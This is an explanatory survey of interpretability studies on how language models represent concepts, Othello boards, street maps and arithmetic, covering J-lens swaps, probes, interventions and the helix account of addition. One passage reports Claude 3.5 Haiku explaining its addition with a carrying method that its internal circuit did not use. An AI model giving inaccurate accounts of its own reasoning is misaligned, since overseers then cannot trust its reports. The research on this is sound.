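Each swap in the Dallas experiment changed the answer to one question, but the integration test requires several questions about the same thing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They first looked for the parts of an activation that a model is ready to put into words.

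Suppose *h* is the activation at some layer. A small change to *h* alters the activations in the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. A matrix called the Jacobian records how strongly each number in the final layer responds to each number in *h*. The researchers averaged this matrix over 1,000 texts to get one matrix *J* for each layer, then computed

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

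Here norm rescales the vector, and *W* is the model's final step, which turns an activation into a score for every token. The result ranks the words that *h* would tend to make the model say, now or later. This method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The logit lens from the translation experiments is the special case in which *J* leaves *h* unchanged. Averaging over many texts matters because an activation may favour a word for reasons that apply only in one text.

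The J-lens gives every token a direction in activation space. The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It carries meaningful content only in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, and even there it accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in activations.

To swap two concepts, the researchers measured how much of each concept's direction an activation contained and exchanged the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". "Spider" appeared in the J-lens, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" with "ant", the model answered "6". Such swaps gave the intended answer in 70% of 50 two-step prompts on Sonnet 4.5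 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the animal before it has the number. If the direction for "spider" just contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same layers.

In the closest thing to a test of whether facts about one thing are stored together, researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts that asked about the capital, the language and the continent. The same swap changed all three answers to China's. They repeated this with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The intended answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

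That is substantial reuse, but it leaves nearly half the trials unexplained. Trials with countries succeeded most often, and trials with number words least often. Failures were more common when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens, so some may have occurred because the lens had the wrong direction, and others because the model computes the answer elsewhere.

Even a perfect score would not show that the model stores facts about China together. The model could use "China" as a key for three separate lookups, one each for capital, language and continent. Changing the key would change all three answers, even though none of the facts affected the others. This would also explain why activation swaps succeed while weight edits fail to spread, since a swap changes which country the model is considering and an edit changes one fact about it. A stricter test would change one property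 inside the activations, such as moving France to Asia, and check whether the model's answers about France's neighbours and time zone also change.

### Tasks that bypass the J-space

Some uses of a concept do not depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question. When asked to name the language, the model answered French. Its answer also changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in that language, and from the peseta to the franc when it was asked for the old currency. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

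In this experiment, the swap did not touch the passage, so the model could continue in Spanish by attending to the original words. A second experiment addresses this by applying a swap at every token. The model read text with lines of roughly equal length, and the researchers changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties. When asked directly about line length, the model gave the altered number, but when it continued the text, it broke the lines in the same place as before. The J-lens showed almost no numbers during this task, although the model must have been tracking length somehow.

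Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say, had similarly uneven effects. When they were removed across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Translations, summaries and sonnets also got worse. Performance hardly changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment or finding an answer in a passage. The removal also harmed arithmetic much less when the model could write out the steps, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

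Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, which in one neuroscience theory is a small shared store of information that many separate brain processes can read. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Most of their numbers come from Anthropic's own models, which outsiders cannot inspect, but *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the work, reproduces a small example on an open model.

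### Whether words are enough

The J-space consists of directions for words because of how the J-lens defines them, so it is not evidence that models represent only symbols. Each direction is defined as one that makes a particular token more likely, so the lens could not have found a shared representation without a name. The lens also misses most concepts whose names take several tokens, and it lists concepts without showing how they relate. For example, it may list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing that the spider has the legs.

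The model's use of these directions is evidence that it has learned more than the symbol level. The "spider" direction affected a calculation even though the word did not appear in the text. In another test, replacing the English directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed a Chinese answer from "big" to "long", which is consistent with the shared multilingual features described earlier. A direction that only stored a spelling would not have these effects. On the conceptual-role view, these connections give "spider" part of its meaning. They are still much less than a mechanism, because a model can recall that spiders have eight legs without representing anything about how spiders walk.

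Gurnee and colleagues also separated the part of a concept's representation that lies in the J-space from the rest. For the unstated middle step of two-step questions, the J-space part made up only about 10 to 15% of the representation. Swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. When the researchers prevented the remainder from acting through the J-space, swapping it changed the answer in only 6% of trials. Even if the remainder is useless for these questions, it may matter for others, since what the model uses to write Spanish or break a line evidently lies outside the J-space.

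The model may handle the seahorse's gender the same way it handles language. Choosing a pronoun is a routine part of continuing a text, like staying in Spanish, while answering a question about the seahorse's gametes takes a deliberate lookup. If gender does work like language, swapping "female" for "male" in the J-space would change the answer from eggs to sperm but could leave the pronouns unchanged. The model would then know enough to connect pronouns and gametes, and would do so when a question required it, but no single feature would control both.

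## Othello boards and street maps

Board games and street maps allow an exact test of the level of wider dynamics. Given a list of moves, a short program can work out where every disc lies, or which corner a taxi has reached, and which moves are legal next. An experimenter can then check a model's representation piece by piece, which isn't possible for a kingdom because nobody can write down its complete state. Researchers have trained networks on such lists to find out whether a network that sees only moves learns to track the board or the city.

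### A network that sees only moves

Two players play Othello on a board of 64 squares, starting with four discs in the centre. They take turns adding a disc, one playing black and the other white. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can therefore change squares some distance from where the new disc is placed, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

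In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on Othello games written as lists of squares, such as "D6". The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The researchers trained it only to predict the next move and gave it no information that the squares form a grid or that discs change colour.

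One version of the network was trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves and another on roughly 112,000 championship games. On games outside the training set, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the first version and 5.17% for the second, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Another copy was trained without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, to check that the network wasn't just recalling games. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate on ordinary games rose only to 0.02%.

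The researchers then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. In the version trained on random games, linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% for a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer, but never got below 25% on the random network. The nonlinear probes were evidently not working out the board by themselves, or they would have succeeded on the random network too.

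### Flipping a disc inside the network

To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues chose one square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from white to black. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers could otherwise recover the original board from information the first edit had missed.

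Changing one disc usually changes which moves are legal. The researchers compared the edited board's *N* legal moves with the network's top *N* predictions, and counted as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. They did this for 1,000 positions that can occur in a game and 1,000 that cannot. The network averaged 0.12 errors on the possible boards and 0.06 on the impossible ones. Without the edit, it would have averaged 2.68 and 2.59.

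The impossible boards provide the stronger evidence. No legal game leads to them, so the network can't have memorised the moves that follow. It must work out legal moves from some representation of the individual squares that still works in combinations that never occurred in training. This is close to what the sceptic about kings asked for, a structure that can be changed in one place with the right consequences elsewhere.

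### "Mine" and "yours"

The failure of linear probes was puzzling, because many features of language models do correspond to directions. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white. The direction for "mine" therefore indicates a black disc on black's turn and a white disc on white's. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine the direction with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do.

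With the new labels, a linear probe read the board with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white. Editing the board also became simpler. The researchers changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by pushing the activations at each layer along the probe's direction for "mine". The predicted moves then had an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Pushing along the direction for "empty" erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

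Sutter and colleagues showed that nonlinear methods can make a network appear to implement almost any algorithm, a worry that the linear result also addresses. The objection that a simple function could read the answer directly off the data is also weaker for the Othello board than for the map in Llama-2. A linear function of the move list can show which squares are occupied, but generally not the colour of the discs, because colour depends on which discs each move trapped.

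Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later extended the result to other networks in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and report that all seven learned the layout of the board and that their board features were very similar.

However, the board does not account for everything Othello-GPT does. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer that had the whole board right with the first that had all the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, the moves often came first, and this became more common as the board filled up. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be able to find them with a simpler rule. It still uses the board at that stage, since editing a disc late in the game changed the predicted moves correctly, with 0.112 errors against 1.988.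 Apparently at least two mechanisms contribute to the same prediction.

### A bag of heuristics

In 2024, researchers reverse-engineered Othello-GPT. Their best guess was that it computes the board with many independent rules, each of which covers a small part of the board and is right often but not always. They called this a bag of heuristics. A network could instead compute the board by applying one general rule for trapping discs everywhere.

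One of these rules concerns four neighbouring squares in a line, A4, B4, C4 and D4:

- If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

A single neuron in the second layer carries out the shift, and a neuron in the first layer blocks it if B4 is empty. The rule makes sense because a disc at A4 often traps discs at B4 and C4 against one at D4. All four discs then belong to the player who just moved, the opponent of whoever moves next.

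But the rule checks only whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not whose discs they hold. The move to A4 may have been legal because it trapped discs along a diagonal, without flipping any in this line. The rule still shifts all three squares towards "yours", which may be wrong. When it is wrong, the network takes longer to settle on the right board, and other rules correct the mistake in later layers. The rule is also tied to these squares, so the same pattern elsewhere on the board needs other neurons.

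The choice of legal moves looked similar. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a particular move legal, such as a line of opposing discs ending in one's own. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detected, with near-perfect accuracy, a group of arrangements that all made the same move legal. Some other neurons responded mainly to how many moves the players had made, which is a useful clue because a corner, for example, can't be legal in the first few moves.

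Othello-GPT's architecture would hide a general rule even if the network had one, so the local checks found inside it do not show that it lacks a real model of Othello. A person follows a game by updating the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need one layer per move to do this, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight. It has to work out the current board from the whole list of moves in a few steps, with many computations running in parallel. An ordinary program for finding legal moves would also look like a mass of local checks if it were spread over parallel hardware. The 2024 researchers, who described their work as an interim report, could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

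These findings are about how the network computes the board, so they do not contradict the evidence that it represents one. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, Othello-GPT has good state-of-the-world understanding because it tracks the facts as they change. The rule about A4 is evidence against principled understanding, which would need one rule for trapping discs that works anywhere on the board.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

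Othello-GPT nearly always predicts a legal move, but this alone is weak evidence that a network tracks the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A tester may have to look many moves ahead to find a sequence that is legal from one position but not from another.

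Their main test used taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example listed an origin, a destination and the directions between them, such as "east" or "northwest". They trained one transformer on shortest routes only, another on shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets.

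All three models seemed to have learned the city's street map. They produced valid routes between new pairs of places 96% to 99% of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest one 97% of the time. A linear probe could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 91% accuracy.

Vafa and colleagues then compared whole continuations instead of single turns. Two routes to the same corner, with the same destination ahead, should allow exactly the same continuations. Compression precision measures how often the model treats such pairs alike. When the corner or the destination differs, some continuations are valid in only one case. Distinction recall is the share of these that the model gets right. The researchers also added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one and let the model continue.

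| Training routes | Current intersection readable | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

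The two models trained on efficient routes failed almost completely when one turn in ten was a detour. The random-walk model performed well until most of its turns were detours, but it still treated two routes to the same place differently half the time. These differences appeared only in longer continuations. When only the next turn was checked, the model scored 100% on compression, the test of whether it treats such routes the same.

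They also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied, adding false streets to the real ones only when a route required them. The map for the random-walk model included streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that would need bridges to cross over others. Occasional errors can't explain this, because when the researchers introduced errors at the same rate into correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

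The two versions of Othello-GPT performed very differently on the same tests. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall, and it still completed 99% of games legally when half its moves were detours. The championship version scored 0.00 and 0.27, and completed only 5% of games legally when one move in ten was a detour. The random-games version, which Nanda and colleagues studied, therefore also behaves as if it tracks the board, at least within the game.

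In both settings, the models trained on random moves behaved more coherently. Their datasets were also much larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomness. Randomness could plausibly help, though, because random play reaches positions that experts avoid, and random walks include the wrong turns that a detour forces on a driver. Ordinary text is probably more like championship play, since chroniclers write much more about what kings did than about what would have happened if they had done something strange.

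Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its answers about which further clues were allowed usually differed between the two sets (compression precision 0.21). This is weaker evidence than the tests on routes, because GPT-4 is now several generations old and the researchers looked only at its written answers.

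### Random labels for boards

These tests all concern the task the network was trained on, while the inductive bias probe tests what the network carries over to a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applies the probe to a range of systems, including planetary orbits, where the state varies continuously. Othello allows a simpler version of the probe because it has a finite number of boards.

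The experimenters toss a coin to label each board 0 or 1. They fine-tune the network on a few move lists with these labels, then have it label other lists. No answer is correct for a board whose label was not in the fine-tuning data. If the network generalises from the board, it should give the same label to two lists that lead to the same board and, across many rounds of coin tosses, often give different labels to lists that lead to different boards.

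Let *s*(*x*) be the board that the move list *x* leads to, and *m*(*x*; *D*) the label that the network gives *x* after fine-tuning on the dataset *D*. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over datasets and pairs of lists that meet the condition after the bar. The inductive bias towards respecting state is

R-IB = E[ 1{*m*(*x*; *D*) = *m*(*x′*; *D*)} | *s*(*x*) = *s*(*x′*) ]

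and the inductive bias towards distinguishing state is

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1{*m*(*x*; *D*) = *m*(*x′*; *D*)} | *s*(*x*) ≠ *s*(*x′*) ]

Suppose lists 1 and 2 lead to board A, and lists 3 and 4 lead to board B. Lists 1 and 3 end with the same move, and so do lists 2 and 4. Here are the labels that three invented networks might give the four lists, in order, after each possible result of the coin tosses:

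| Labels of A and B | Network that uses the board | Network that merges A and B | Network that uses the last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| R-IB | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D-IB | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network that merges the boards gets a perfect R-IB, so both scores are necessary. Even the ideal network has a D-IB of 0.5, because two boards receive the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, so those scores aren't directly comparable with the numbers in this example.

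### What the networks carried over

For the main test, the researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games. Its top prediction was then a legal move 99.9% of the time. They fine-tuned copies of this model on 100 sets of 100 labelled examples, and did the same with an untrained network for comparison.

| Transformer | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |
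| Untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 |

Training on Othello did not make the transformer more likely to treat two move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and it made the model more likely to confuse different boards. Results were more mixed for the other four architectures in the study, which read the moves one at a time and keep a running memory. Training on Othello raised their R-IB, for example from 0.303 to 0.682 in Mamba, but lowered their D-IB.

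Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves, since next-move prediction requires only those. To test this, they split the D-IB score by whether two different boards had the same legal moves. A lower score means that the network more often gives the two boards the same label. The transformer scored 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones, so it does tend to group boards this way. All five architectures showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted board often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of moves.

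Legal moves can explain only part of why the trained transformer merges different boards. Even for boards with different legal moves, it scored 0.625, well below the untrained network's overall score of 0.843.

The scores also depend on the details of the test. With 10 labelled examples instead of 100, the trained transformer's R-IB was 0.862 and its D-IB was 0.363. With 500 examples, they were 0.578 and 0.853. The test lists all came from 210 openings that use the same ten moves in different orders. The researchers chose these openings so that a network couldn't succeed just by noticing that two lists contained the same moves, but the openings cover a very small part of the game.

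### Whether the results conflict

The interventions suggest that a transformer trained on Othello represents the board internally, while the inductive bias probe suggests that it doesn't use such a representation when it generalises. The best explanations would allow both results to be true of the same network, though the results could also differ because the experiments used different networks, one with eight layers and the other with twelve.

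A network's activations contain much besides the board, including which moves the players made and in what order. As with other failures to transfer, fine-tuning may have found a shortcut, such as using the order of moves, while the part of the network that predicts legal moves still uses the board. Researchers could then read the board from the activations, and it would control the next move, but the network would generalise from something else.

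The random labels also make the test unusually hard, because two boards that differ in a single disc may get opposite labels. A network that represents the board square by square would tend to give them the same label, which lowers its D-IB even though it is using the board. A low R-IB is harder to explain this way, because a network that relied only on the board would always give identical boards the same label.

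Some of Vafa and colleagues' own results support this reading. They also fine-tuned the transformer to report whether black or white had more discs, which depends on the board in a simple way. It was right 95.6% of the time if it had first been trained to predict Othello moves, and 75.4% if it hadn't. The earlier training also helped on two other tasks about where the black discs lay. The network therefore learned something from predicting moves that helped it answer new questions about the board, but these results don't show whether that was the board representation.

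Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Vafa and colleagues (2024) count a model as having recovered a world if it allows exactly the valid sequences, however it does so. Li and colleagues (2025) define world models by what is inside the network. They point out that a lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly without containing anything worth calling a model of the game. Their criteria require a representation of the current state but not of how actions change it. By that definition, Othello-GPT has a world model even if it updates the board with a bag of heuristics. The taxi models are harder to classify because, although their current intersection was readable, nobody in the 2024 study edited it to see whether the next directions changed.

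An intervention could also show whether a network uses its representation of the board for a new task. After fine-tuning the network on random labels, an experimenter could edit its activations to flip one disc, so that they represent another board whose label is known. If the network's answer changes to that board's label, the network is using the board for the task. If only its predicted moves change, it has learned the labels from something else.

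## Addition and comparing quantities

Othello-GPT was trained only on moves, so results on it may not carry over to models trained on ordinary text. Researchers can examine those models just as precisely using addition, which has an exact procedure for any two whole numbers. Children learn it as adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens. Researchers can also test a model on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100. In most of the experiments below, the model has to complete a line such as "36 + 59 =" without writing out any intermediate steps.

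### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced this sum, 36 + 59, in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same method they used for the route from Dallas to Austin. They found two main paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for the rough size of the two numbers lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for that pair of endings, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

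Haiku gets the 9 in 95 from the estimate. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate off by less than 5 is always closest to the right one. The schoolbook method adds 3 tens and 5 tens to get 8 tens, then adds the carried 1 to get 9, but this circuit has no carrying step.

The feature for a pair of endings works like an entry in the addition table for single digits. The model needs such an intermediate step because of how features compute. A feature becomes active when the total of its inputs is above zero. If *a* contributes *u*(*a*) and *b* contributes *v*(*b*), the total is *f*(*a*, *b*) = *u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*), and so

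*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore can't get from two separate numbers to their sum in a single step.

Researchers at Anthropic tested the circuit by suppressing parts of it. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the original tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91. The account isn't exact, because 6 + 6 would make the expected answer 92. Suppressing the features for rough size didn't affect the path for the last digit.

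When asked how it had got 95, Haiku said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the circuit that produced 95 had the same features as before and did no carrying. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of calculating. Haiku can therefore describe the carrying procedure correctly without using it, so a model's description of its method is poor evidence about the mechanism.

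### Neurons that respond to patterns of numbers

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism behind the four basic arithmetic operations in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used patching to find the components that affect the answer, then replaced every other component's activations with their averages. In Llama3-8B, the remaining circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer on problems that the full model solves. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to get the answers right.

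The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one recognisable pattern. One neuron becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one number, such as whether it is even, and often pass this information to later layers instead of favouring particular answers. The researchers conclude that the models use a bag of heuristics, like the one in Othello-GPT, in which each rule adds a little to the score of the right answer.

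Two ablation experiments support this. Removing every neuron for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. In the second experiment, the researchers chose neurons separately for each problem, removing those for patterns the problem fit. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for patterns the problem didn't fit. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

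In Pythia's training snapshots, the final set of neurons built up gradually between step 23,000 and the end of training. At every stage, removing the matching neurons ruined the answers. If an exact procedure had suddenly replaced stored cases, as in grokking, the neurons that mattered should have changed abruptly. But the analysis can't rule out such a change before step 23,000.

The researchers chose the patterns themselves, and a neuron needed only a 60% overlap with a pattern to count as a match. They also point out that these models receive "226" as a single token. The schoolbook method works on separate digits, so models that read one digit at a time might add differently.

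### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how a model represents a single number. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 sums right. As a number *a* increases, part of its activation changes steadily and part repeats in cycles. They therefore modelled the activation as

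*h*(*a*) = *C* *B*(*a*)

where *B*(*a*) lists *a* itself, followed by cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. That makes nine values, and the matrix *C*, which the researchers fitted to the activations, turns them into a full activation. With only one period, the numbers would lie along a helix, like points on a coiled spring. With four, each number has a position on four circles at once.

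A model could add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle. On the circle with period 10, each step of 1 is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324, leaving out full turns. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after a full turn, which is the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, each step is only 3.6 degrees. The angles there add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95, but a small error could change the answer to 94 or 96. The circle with period 10 separates those numbers easily. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks.

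To test the helix, they gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong number in it and replaced that number's activation with the helix approximation of the right number's activation. The table shows how much this raised the right answer's pre-softmax score at the best layer. For comparison, they also tried patching in the real activation and two other approximations of it, one using the nine directions in which activations vary most and the other using a polynomial with nine terms.

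| Problem | Real activation | Helix | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| *a* odd or even | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix did nearly as well as the real activation, but a helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not. Deleting the helix's dimensions hurt the model about as much as deleting the whole activation. On division, multiplication and the equation, however, the helix did worse than the nine main directions, so GPT-J probably represents something about numbers that the helix does not capture.

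In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that layers 14 to 18 use the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, but they could not isolate the calculation. They therefore have good evidence for the inputs and output of the addition, but not for how the model computes the sum. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J, and they acknowledge that a model may use the Clock algorithm together with other methods.

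Models can also learn to add without circular representations. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models from scratch on addition. When answers spanned several tokens, the models had to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000, and they developed circular representations. When each answer was one token, several strategies worked, and the representations depended on which version of gradient descent the researchers used.

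### How both accounts can be true

Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and their accounts are compatible because the helix describes the neurons' input, while the heuristics describe when the neurons activate.

Suppose a neuron reads the circle with period 10 in the direction of 6. Its input is cos(2π(*a* − 6)/10), which is 1 for 6, 16 and 26 and about 0.81 for the numbers next to them. If the neuron responds only when this input is above 0.9, it detects numbers ending in 6. With the same threshold, a neuron that reads the circle with period 100 in the direction of 36 responds to numbers from 29 to 43. Nikankin and colleagues found patterns of both kinds.

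To test this link in GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to its most important neurons, about 1% of the total, as combinations of waves with the helix's periods. Replacing the real inputs with the modelled ones kept about 75% of the performance. Researchers at Anthropic found some features in Haiku that these waves don't describe, such as one for sums that begin with 9.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found both structures in Llama-3.1-8B (*Arithmetic in the Wild*, 2026). They identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer, that help to add. The neurons fall into groups, and each group computes the sum on a circle with a particular period.

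The same neurons work on months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February. The researchers showed this by patching the result from the question about August into ordinary sums, which made the model answer 14. Such patches gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct, and never made a month more likely. Patching in the other direction, from 6 + 8 into a question about months, made the model answer February.

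The model also represents the twelve months as a circle, but it does not seem to add by counting forward around that circle. The researchers could not reliably find a circle of months at the last token at layer 18, where the addition takes place. It appeared at that token only in later layers, after the model had computed the sum.

### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

To compare 110 cm with 1.2 m, a model has to combine each number with its unit. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five Qwen3 models and two Olmo 3 models, with metric and imperial units of length and mass.

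They measured how close a comparison is by its quantity margin. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the numbers and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the sizes of their units in metres, the margin is

(log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*₁ − log *s*₂)

The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the base-10 logarithms of the numbers differ by about 1.96 and those of the units by −2. The margin is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. All the models did well when the margin was large and much worse when it was close to zero.

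To find out what the models rely on, the researchers trained simple regressions to predict how strongly a model prefers one answer over the other. The table gives the share of variation these regressions explain (*R*²) for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on metric lengths. Close comparisons are those with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2.

| Information given to the regression | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
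|---|---|---|
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Exact difference in numbers and exact difference in units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Quantity margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |

The most useful information was very coarse. In most close comparisons between different units, the larger number goes with the smaller unit, so number size and unit size favor different answers. The regression could still predict the model's preference from these cues alone. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the models combine heuristics about numbers and units and that exact conversion to a common scale doesn't fully explain their answers.

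The table is slightly biased against exact conversion. The exact differences contain more information than the coarse cues but predicted the model's answers far worse, so much of the coarse cues' advantage comes from giving the regression a yes-or-no variable. A model that converted units perfectly might switch answers abruptly at a margin of zero, and a regression on the continuous margin would predict that badly. The drop in accuracy near zero is better evidence against exact conversion, because a model that converted perfectly would stay accurate there.

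The researchers also patched the model's activations, inserting the difference in numbers from one comparison and the difference in units from another into a third. The model's answers followed these patched values more reliably than when the researchers patched each quantity's size on a common scale. This is good evidence that the model uses the two differences. But the predicted answer depended on whether the differences added up to more than zero, which is the exact rule for finding the larger quantity. The interventions therefore support the claim that the model splits the problem into numbers and units, while the case for heuristics depends on the models' errors.

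Sasaki and colleagues state that their methods do not uniquely identify the computation inside the model, a limit shared by other attempts to match an algorithm to a network. They also examined a version of Qwen3 that writes out its reasoning, and it often converted the units correctly there. Their conclusions apply only to answers given without written reasoning.

### When a collection of rules is an algorithm

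As with Othello-GPT, finding neurons that each follow a narrow rule does not show whether the model has a general procedure. Whether the model uses heuristics or an algorithm depends on what those neurons compute together.

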